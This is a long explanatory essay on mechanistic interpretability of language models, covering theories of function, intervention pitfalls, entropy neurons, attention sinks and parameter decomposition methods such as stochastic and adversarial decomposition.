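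Millikan's account of "normal" suggests that the head isn't defective merely because it differs from most heads of the same type. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but a vacuum still wouldn't be normal for mice. She thinks what is normal for mice depends on the conditions in which they survived in the past. For a network, the corresponding conditions would presumably be the kinds of text on which training shaped the head.

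*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* defends Cummins's approach, arguing that the usual argument that such accounts cannot allow for malfunction is deeply flawed, and that the boundary with historical accounts is less sharp than people assume. A defender could say that an analysis of the original model assigns the head a function, which the head in the damaged copy fails to perform. That head is easy to identify in a network because the copy has the same layout and started from the same weights. But the shared starting weights are a historical fact, which supports the claim that the two kinds of account are close. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists need a notion of normal function, as well as a more minimal one, to explain how bodies operate.

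On both accounts, a prediction can be wrong without a malfunction. If the later sentence turns out to be about Senator Ruiz, the induction head still favours "Okafor" because it has matched and copied just as it did in training.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

The selected-effect account needs training to resemble selection. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights $w$ by a small step:

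$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The loss $L$ measures how bad the predictions are on a random batch of training examples. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

This differs from evolution because there is usually only one network, so no variants compete, and because the changes are not random. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts gradient descent as selection, arguing that allowing a biased search does little harm. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* similarly stresses that training tends to keep arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error. But *Learning and selection* argues that many learning processes are not selection processes, and that this is a problem for theories that derive mental content from selection.

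The word "selection" may matter less than whether the explanation works. The gradient in effect compares the network with slightly different versions of itself, without anyone building those versions. If stronger copying would lower the loss, the next step strengthens copying for that reason. The head then exists partly because of what it did earlier in training, which is the sort of historical cause Millikan's account requires. The head doesn't strictly fit her main definition, under which an item is a copy of earlier ones, but a looser version could require only that training kept the part because of its effects.

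Millikan's theory also allows derived functions, which an item gets from the device that produced it. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that these can cover traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime. Engineers keep using gradient descent because it produces networks that predict well, so a head might inherit a function from gradient descent even if training isn't selection. But that function might be no more specific than improving predictions, and someone investigating the head would want to know that it copies.

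### By-products of training

Parts of a trained model can also have effects that training did not favour. Suppose that when a model writes a long answer, its induction head helps it get stuck repeating one phrase. Cummins could say that, relative to an analysis of how the model gets stuck, the head functions as part of a loop. On the selected-effect account, looping is a side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat. During the main stage of training, the model predicted existing text and never read its own output, so looping couldn't have been why training kept the head.

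Some components may not have been useful at all. Weights start at random values, and a few patterns could simply be left over. Many training procedures discourage this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(w) + \lambda w\big)$$

In this simple version, the weights stop changing when the bracket is zero, which means $-\partial L/\partial w_k = \lambda w_k$ for each weight $w_k$. A weight can then stay nonzero only if shrinking it slightly would increase the loss. This gives some reason to think that parts which survive long training are useful. It doesn't show which of a part's effects are useful and which are side effects, because the same weights produce both. To test whether an induction head forms because it copies, one could block its copying during training, leave its other effects alone, and see whether the head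 still forms.

A component's function might also change after it forms. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which was first sold as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children played with it. Further training could likewise adapt a copying head to a new task. Someone using a selected-effect account would then have to say which stage of training determines the head's function. Cummins's account avoids this question, and it seems better suited to a researcher who wants to know what a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis should explain present capacities, but treats history as relevant to function.

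### Whether networks have mechanisms to find

Philosophers of interpretability also disagree about whether networks divide into parts as mechanistic explanation requires. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should borrow the life sciences' strategies for discovering how complex systems are organised. Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, argues that central examples in the field are not mechanistic explanations, because such explanations depend on decomposing a system into parts and the evidence suggests that neural networks are hard to decompose.

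How serious this is depends on what counts as a part. Glennan once required that researchers be able, in principle, to take a part out of a mechanism and study it elsewhere. An induction head in a two-layer model comes fairly close to meeting that requirement, but a head that does several jobs in a large model may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now use a broader definition, which requires only that parts and their interactions be organised so as to be responsible for the behaviour. The parts can overlap or be spread across the system. Williams and colleagues also deny that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each proposal by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change behaviour. A network might therefore divide neatly into parts that explain how it handles repeated names, even if no such division explains how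 it produces jokes.

Even if Stein is right about a particular network, some functional analysis may still be possible. Cummins pointed out that we can explain how a person who knows nothing about cooking bakes a cake by listing the steps of the recipe, each of which the whole person carries out. Researchers could similarly break a model's behaviour into simpler steps without finding a separate component for each, though they would learn nothing about the function of any one component this way.

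## How can a part's job be found without naming what it represents?

Researchers can learn a lot about a component before deciding what it stands for, or whether it stands for anything. Pierucci and colleagues consider a component identified when researchers can find it again, measure it and change it with repeatable effects. Interpreting it is a further step, which means stating its content in human concepts. The name "latent 14325" is enough for identification because it refers to one direction in Gemma without describing it. They propose a sequence of steps that ends with labeling the component. They designed it for representations that match no human concept, and they have not yet tried it on a real candidate. But interpretability researchers already use most of the steps separately, and the steps don't require the component to be unusual.

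### From location to label

Researchers first need a repeatable way to find the component. They can identify a neuron by its layer and number, but for a direction they need the weight to apply to each activation. The component should turn up on different texts and, ideally, with different methods. Many sparse autoencoder latents would fail this test, because retraining an autoencoder often produces different ones.

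Next, researchers change the component and see what happens. If $Z$ is its value and $Y$ is the outcome, they check whether

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

where "do" means that someone set the value instead of just observing it, and $\delta$ is the size of the change. They must be able to measure the outcome, but it doesn't have to make sense to them.

To rule out general disturbance, researchers compare the component with random directions. Suppose that turning up a direction raises the share of refusals from 10% to 30%. If turning up random directions by the same amount raises it to 28%, the chosen direction has hardly any effect of its own. Researchers should also check that the text stays fluent, since a model that produces gibberish will do worse at everything. Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing the two explanations with a Bayes factor:

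$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)}$$

Here $D$ is the data from the interventions and their controls. $H_0$ attributes every change to differences between texts and to general disturbance, while $H_1$ adds an effect specific to the component. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. The Bayes factor doesn't measure the effect's size, so researchers have to estimate that separately.

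Researchers then choose the component, outcome and analysis before repeating the test on new data. Otherwise, they could mistake a chance result for a real effect. If they test all 16,000 latents of an autoencoder and accept any result that would occur by chance one time in a thousand, about 16 latents will pass even if none affects the outcome. Few of those would pass again on new texts.

Once a component's effect has held up under testing, researchers can describe the component's geometry and its links to other parts, including whether a single direction captures it, in which layers it persists, and which components write to it or read from it. Much of this can be done without a label. Someone who had never heard of weekdays could still find the circle on which some models arrange them, notice seven clusters, and test what happens when an activation moves from one cluster to the next.

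The label comes last because an early label influences which tests people run. Someone who has decided that a latent means "coffee" will probably test it on texts about drinks, and may never find out that it is also active on coffins. But following this order strictly has a drawback, because a guess about what a component means often suggests a good experiment. It seems enough to require that the evidence for a component's job would still hold if the label were wrong.

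### How interventions mislead

Even with good controls, ablation can push activations outside the range in which a network normally operates. For example, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting a few of the huge activations on attention sinks to zero ruined LLaMA-2-7B's predictions, while fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. Someone who had tried only zero might have concluded that these activations carry vital information about the text, when later layers just depend on their being large.

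Substituting a component's average value isn't always safe either. If a component's value is always either −1 or 1, its average may be 0, a value it never takes. Researchers can instead substitute a value that occurs naturally, usually the component's activation on another text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo and colleagues disabled induction heads in a similar way, by making each head attend only to the first token, where such heads mostly attend when there is nothing to copy.

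Other parts can also compensate for a part that researchers remove. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a language model and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so encourages a network to develop backups. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the removed part does little.

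Removing one component can understate its role if other parts compensate, so researchers can also remove components in groups. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled one induction head in GPT-2 Small, the activity of a neuron in the last layer fell considerably. Disabling either of two other induction heads made no substantial difference, but disabling them along with the first reduced the neuron's activity further. Researchers can also hold later parts at the values they had before a removal. If the removal has a large effect when later parts are held fixed but a small one when they are free to respond, those parts were compensating for it.

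*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes a less obvious way that patching a single direction can mislead. Suppose a component has two activations, neither of which helps the model choose verbs. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although later layers would produce a plural verb if it became positive.

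Now suppose a researcher tests the direction that gives both activations equal weight. The activations are $(1, 0)$ for a plural sentence and $(-1, 0)$ for a singular one. Patching gives the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along this direction and leaves everything else alone:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch changes the second activation to 1, which switches on a dormant pathway that the model never uses by itself. The model then writes a plural verb, which makes the direction look as if it encodes grammatical number.

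Patching both activations completely would reveal the problem, because the result would be $(1, 0)$ and the verb would stay singular. The researcher could also inspect the weights, see that no later layer reads the first activation, and drop it from the direction. The two sentences would then have the same value along the remaining direction, so patching would change nothing. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that some good explanations would count as illusions by Makelov's definition. An explanation that fails these checks therefore deserves further investigation, but it may still be right.

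### Neurons that regulate confidence

Entropy neurons, found in a model's last MLP layer, show how much researchers can learn about a neuron without labeling what it represents. Stolfo and colleagues identified them from the weights alone. For each neuron, they calculated how much it would directly raise or lower each token's score, and then the variance of these effects across the vocabulary. A neuron with variance near zero changes all the scores by about the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities. Six neurons in GPT-2 Small had very low variance but unusually large weights. Since weight decay penalizes large weights, these neurons were probably useful in some other way.

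GPT-2 Small's final matrix turns 768 activations into 50,257 scores, but it almost ignores about a dozen directions in the stream. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. They affect the output in the same way as Gemma's latent 14325, by adding to the overall size by which the model divides the stream just before the final matrix. Leaving out constants, the score of token $t$ is

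$$s_t = \frac{w_t \cdot (x + u)}{\|x + u\|} \approx \frac{w_t \cdot x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2}}$$

where $u$ is what the neuron adds, $x$ is the rest of the stream, and $w_t$ is the matrix's row for that token. The approximation holds if the matrix ignores $u$ and if $u$ is at right angles to $x$. When $u$ is about 1.73 times as large as $x$, the denominator doubles and every score halves.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. Their probabilities are

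$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.12$$

Halving the scores gives 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The model is less confident, but it still ranks the same token first, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens, then repeated this with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing the factor substantially reduced the effect for the six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

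Baroni and colleagues, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced it with multiplication by a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the models a little more so that they could adjust. In the modified GPT-2 Medium, holding the entropy neurons at a fixed value no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Disabling the neurons is probably only part of the reason, since removing normalisation affects every layer. The experiments also tested a common shortcut that estimates a component's direct effect by treating the normalisation factor as fixed. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates were wrong by about half the size of the true effect on average.

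On real text, the entropy neurons reduce the loss from confident mistakes. After "Mes" in one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence. One of the six neurons, number 2378, was active at that point and reduced the loss. Across many tokens, this neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but prevented some of the largest losses when the model was confidently wrong.

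The same neuron has a large effect on the model's predictions when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens repeated once, so that its induction heads could copy the continuation. They then capped the neuron's activity at its average from the first half. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions in the second half by up to 70%. The induction heads therefore make the model more confident, but they also help activate this neuron, which makes the model less confident.

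In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found the same opposition when models answered questions about a passage in the prompt. In the three models they tested, disabling five induction heads typically reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, whereas disabling five random heads made almost no difference. Fixing 30 entropy neurons at their averages lowered the entropy of the models' answers, while fixing 50 random neurons barely changed it. Entropy neurons can therefore make a model appear unsure even when it copies a correct answer from the passage, which is a problem for anyone who uses entropy to detect made-up answers.

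Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Copying Modulation* that these neurons have the more specific job of suppressing copying. They gave models false statements such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", then gave them the start of the same sentence to complete. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, answered "English", but switched to "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values.

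Such switches were rare. In Phi-1.5, 0.4% of the answers based on the model's own knowledge changed to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% when the researchers held random sets of neurons fixed instead. Where the original answer had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the copied one, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, between 7 and 9% of the random sets changed answers at least as often as the entropy neurons did. Pure rescaling can't explain any of these switches, because the models always chose the highest-scoring token, and rescaling doesn't change which token that is. The switches must come from the small direct effects that the neurons still have on particular tokens. Suppressing copying therefore seems to be at most a minor part of the entropy neurons' job.

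It is also unclear how widely the original description of these neurons applies. In Llama 3 8B, Tighidet and colleagues found neurons that write to the ignored directions but have smaller weights than most, so they stopped selecting entropy neurons by large weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. The entropy neurons were largely the same, with similar weights, and the paper concluded that they can't explain the change in the models' confidence. But the same neurons could receive different inputs, so their activity is worth comparing too.

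### Do these neurons represent uncertainty?

The evidence for the neurons' job doesn't depend on what they represent, but one could still argue that they represent the model's uncertainty. They partly meet Harding's criteria. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the activity of each of the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium at its average, the model's predictions got worse, so the variation in their activity must carry some information that the model uses.

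Repeated text makes it doubtful that this information is simply how uncertain the model is. When a passage repeats, the model is rightly very confident, but neuron 2378 is more active than it was the first time. Stolfo and colleagues found preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to an internal signal that copying has occurred. The neuron might represent repetition or a risk of overconfidence, which repetition often brings.

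These readings differ over what counts as an error. Suppose a model copies a correct answer from a passage and its entropy neurons become active. This may be a false alarm if the neurons represent a risk of overconfidence, but the activity is correct if they represent repetition. Researchers could test the two readings on texts in which phrases repeat but sometimes continue differently, with an earlier cue that shows when. Neurons that represent repetition should be equally active whether or not the continuation changes, while neurons that represent a risk of overconfidence should be more active when copying is about to fail. Shea's account gives some reason to expect the second result, because hedging reduced the training loss only when confident predictions were wrong.

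### How massive activations form

With attention sinks, the uncertainty is more about what job they do. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations on sink tokens through several language models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in the second layer adds enormous values to a few activations. Later layers hardly change them until an MLP near the end cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

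For the affected activations, the MLP's output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised list of activations, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. A token closely aligned with $s$ gets an enormous output. A token with a tenth of that alignment gets only a hundredth of the output, so most tokens are hardly affected.

The first token in a text nearly always lines up with $s$. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in a fixed way that moves it towards $s$, whatever comes later. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can do the same elsewhere in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

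A few activations account for nearly all of these tokens' size, so rescaling leaves the rest close to zero and makes the tokens almost identical. Their keys are therefore also nearly constant, and an attention head can learn queries that match them by default. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is smaller than other keys but still attracts attention because it points in a similar direction to the other tokens' queries.

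### What attention sinks are for

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens could become too alike to be useful. A head that attends mainly to a token with a small value blends very little. If sinks exist for this reason, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, where there is more blending to control. Barbero and colleagues report both trends. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of the attention heads form strong sinks.

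They also changed "greatest" to "best" in a text given to Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' activations. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts every text. Over-mixing would predict this result, but because Gemma was trained with that token, removing it may also push the model's activations outside their normal range.

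New models avoid that problem because they can adapt to the change during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, altering the design or training of each. In their results below, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
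|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention or MLP block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each activation separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head that depends on current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head that stays the same for every text | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

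Massive activations and sinks don't have to occur together. Extra normalisation reduced the largest activation by 86% but left sinks almost as common. Training only on later positions made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Perplexity hardly changed in either case, so a model can predict text well without both.

Other experiments also show that sinks can persist when massive activations shrink. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 Medium, the overall size of the first token's activations fell from about 3,600 to less than 500, but the share of heads with sinks fell only from 55% to 45%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that another change to training suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted. For *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), researchers held the three most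 extreme activations fixed in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using three random ones as a control. They concluded that whether massive activations cause sinks depends on the model's architecture.

The results with gates suggest that models use sinks to switch heads off in some situations and on in others. A gate multiplies a head's output and can reduce it almost to zero. Sinks nearly disappeared when the gate could respond to the current activations, but remained common when it was the same for every text. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that switches on and off this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which has the smallest value and so changes the stream very little.

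Switching heads off would also limit over-mixing, so both explanations could be partly right, but gating currently has better support. If preventing over-mixing were the main purpose, sinks should matter most in long texts, yet the models trained only on later positions had far fewer of them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words, by taking attention away from distant ones when these aren't useful. When they kept short contexts in training and raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the sink ratio rose from 42% to 46%, a small change in the direction Barbero and colleagues predict.

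### Does a sink represent anything?

One could argue that a massive activation represents the start of a text, or a boundary within it, because it carries information about a token's position and later heads use it. This representation could even be wrong. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.6% of the vocabulary, mostly rare characters, did not produce massive activations when placed first in a text, and one could say that the model failed to recognise the start of the text in those cases.

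But being first doesn't explain why the activation is useful. Attention heads need something that is always available and adds almost nothing, and the first token happens to meet both requirements. An explicit constant that isn't part of the text did the same job in the GPT-2 model trained with one. On Shea's account, this is a good reason to deny that the activation represents the start of the text.

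The amount of attention a head gives the sink, however, changes with the text. In Gemma's apostrophe head, strong attention to the start token indicates that the previous token is not an apostrophe, and the amount of attention determines whether the head changes the residual stream. If anything here has content, it is probably the match between the head's queries and the apostrophe's key, which people can easily describe.

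## Can a network's weights be divided into working parts?

Entropy neurons were convenient to study because each one is a single neuron. Many of a network's functions don't correspond to individual neurons, heads or layers, so researchers first have to decide how to divide the network into parts. Sparse autoencoders divide its activations, and a newer group of methods divides its weights.

### Why divide the weights

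A direction in the activations shows what is present at some stage of a computation, but not how the weights compute it. For example, one direction may be strong when the subject of a sentence is plural, and another, in a later layer, may be strong when a plural verb is coming. Finding these two directions doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the other.

Researchers often use transcoders for this. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. Because it is built from different parts than the layer it replaces, it may compute the right output in a different way. A transcoder with more latents can also replace one general step with many narrow ones, even if the layer applies the same simple operation to every input.

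Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing the weights themselves into parameter components. Each component is a full set of weights with the same layout as the network's own, though most of its entries may be zero. For example, if a network has one mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue, a single component could contain the whole mechanism, even though it might use neurons scattered over several layers. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

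A good set of components must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component should be as computationally simple as possible.

### Splitting a small matrix

Suppose a layer multiplies two activations by a matrix $W$, and that its inputs are always multiples of $(1, 1)$ or of $(1, -1)$. The matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

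$W$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 4)$ and $(1, -1)$ into $(4, 2)$, and all four weights contribute both times. But the left-hand matrix in the sum turns $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 4)$ by itself and gives zero for $(1, -1)$, while the right-hand matrix turns $(1, -1)$ into $(4, 2)$ and gives zero for $(1, 1)$. Each input therefore needs only one of the two matrices.

Both matrices have rank one, which means that each is a column multiplied by a row:

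$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row sets the direction that the component reads from its input, and the column sets the direction that it writes to its output.

Other ways of dividing $W$ also give components that add up to $W$. We could put its left column in one component and its right column in the other. Both would have rank one, but the input $(1, 1)$ would need both, since $(3, 3) + (-1, 1) = (2, 4)$. Or we could leave $W$ whole. Every input would then need only one component, but that component would have rank two and do two jobs.

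A matrix can have more components than it has rows. In the earlier example of superposition, three features shared two activations. The matrix that maps those features to the activations has two rows and three columns, and each column is a component that matters only when its feature is present. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, would find at most two components.

### Choosing components with gradients

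In real networks nobody knows the components in advance, so a training procedure has to find them. The version that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses three losses. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second penalises any difference between the original network's output and the output of a network that keeps only the $k$ components with the largest estimated effect on the output. The method uses gradients to make these estimates. The third pushes the components in use towards low rank and few layers.

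Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models, tiny networks whose mechanisms researchers think they already know. In one, five features shared two activations, and in another, 40 shared ten. The method found a component for each feature. On average, the components pointed in nearly the same direction as the true columns (a cosine similarity of at least 0.996, where 1 means the same direction), but they were only about 89% and 94% as long.

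A harder toy model used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, so several functions had to share each neuron. The components still separated the functions, although some also computed part of a second function.

The method was impractical for larger networks because every component took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess $k$, and a bad guess could spoil the result. Gradients can also give very inaccurate estimates of the effect of removing a component.

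### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems that June. To save memory, they divided each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can group into larger components afterwards. Instead of choosing a fixed number with gradients, they trained a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance, $g$, on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

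$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present, and the output should be the same regardless.

In the small example, the right-hand matrix would have an importance of 0 on the input $(1, 1)$, because every multiple of it maps that input to zero. If we had divided $W$ by columns instead, weakening either column would change the output, so both would need an importance of 1.

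This version has four losses. One compares the weights with the sum of the subcomponents, as before. Two compare the outputs before and after subcomponents are randomly removed, either in all layers at once or in one layer at a time. The fourth adds up $|g|^p$, with $p > 0$, over all subcomponents. Without this last loss, the method could treat every subcomponent as important and never remove any.

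On the toy models of superposition, the average cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. Bushnaq and colleagues also added a matrix that passes two activations on unchanged. A transcoder could keep dividing this step into narrower cases, but their method found only two subcomponents, the minimum for a rank-two matrix.

For the model with 50 neurons, the two versions gave different results on the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. The older one divided it into about 100 components, one for each function. The newer one found 50 subcomponents that the network nearly always used together, which amounts to one component containing the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of $k$, and the newer components do match the neurons' contributions more closely. But the researchers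 had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the toy model could not provide an independent check for this matrix.

### Removing the worst possible combination

Removing subcomponents at random was too weak a test for language models. With thousands of subcomponents, the small errors from random removal can mostly cancel out. An adversary could make the errors add up by removing only the subcomponents that push the output one way and keeping those that push it the other way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that after training with random removal alone, removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents could still ruin the output.

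Their third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore searches for the values of $r$ that do the most damage and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. It keeps the random removals, the penalty on importance and the comparison with the original weights.

It also adds a fifth loss to fix a different fault. Sometimes one rank-one subcomponent did two unrelated jobs on different texts. Splitting it would not reduce the penalty on importance, because the two halves together would be important just as often. The new loss penalises frequent use more than proportionally. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at $s$ positions in a batch of text and 0 elsewhere, its penalty is proportional to

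$$s \log_2(1 + s)$$

For 50 positions this comes to about 284, whereas two subcomponents with 25 positions each come to about 235, so splitting pays.

Testing many combinations also rules out decompositions that only store memorised answers. A decomposition could have one component for every training text, each able to reproduce the right output alone, plus another that makes the total equal the original weights. If researchers removed everything except the component for the current text, this decomposition would look perfect. Leaving some of the other components partly switched on would expose the problem.

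### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the third version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to activations and activations to scores. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

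The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents removed. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
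| Unimportant subcomponents removed completely | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing all the subcomponents that the method judged unimportant raised the loss by only 0.23, but that is enough to match the loss of a model that has had just 12% of its training. Both figures describe the result fairly, because loss falls slowly late in training. Much of what the model learned late seems to depend on subcomponents that the method would discard.

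The adversary could do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps to improve its choice, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers consider this decomposition too fragile, though they don't think a decomposition should resist every possible attack, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny effects from thousands of parts the model is hardly using. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough.

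Deciding which parts each text needs also takes a lot of computation. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

Whether a few subcomponents appear to explain a prediction fully can depend on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues found that keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 89.5%. Some of the six carry the information that the princess is female, and the rest respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But when an adversary partly restored the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A selection trained to withstand the adversary needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability dropped to 44.3%.

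So the six parts are enough to produce the word, but the model uses many more. The six probably do better than the whole model because they leave out the parts that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier research that identified small circuits by removing everything else.

### How the parts compare with transcoder latents

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers of the model with transcoders. For a given number of active parts, their method kept the loss lower under all three ways they counted the parts. The comparison favoured their method, because the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer's output, while the subcomponents were trained to preserve the model's final predictions.

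Training the transcoders on the final predictions too removed the advantage but made the transcoders fragile. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when given such activations again, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. This supports the main argument for dividing weights, which is that a subset of the network's own weights is less able to substitute a different computation for the original.

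The number of parts in use was also more stable than with transcoders. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one above. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. In one comparison, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder matched more than one latent in a larger version, compared with 2.7% for subcomponents.

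But the parts themselves changed between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Across these runs, the directions that subcomponents read and write had average best-match similarities of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for ordinary transcoders and 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Paulo and Belrose found a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders, but it seems to be worse here. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a stable number of parts does not mean that the method has found the only valid set.

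### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network whose parts are easier to separate, instead of dividing a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such networks at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

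The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts as possible at their average values while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activity as a key to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's activity to predict the matching closing mark.

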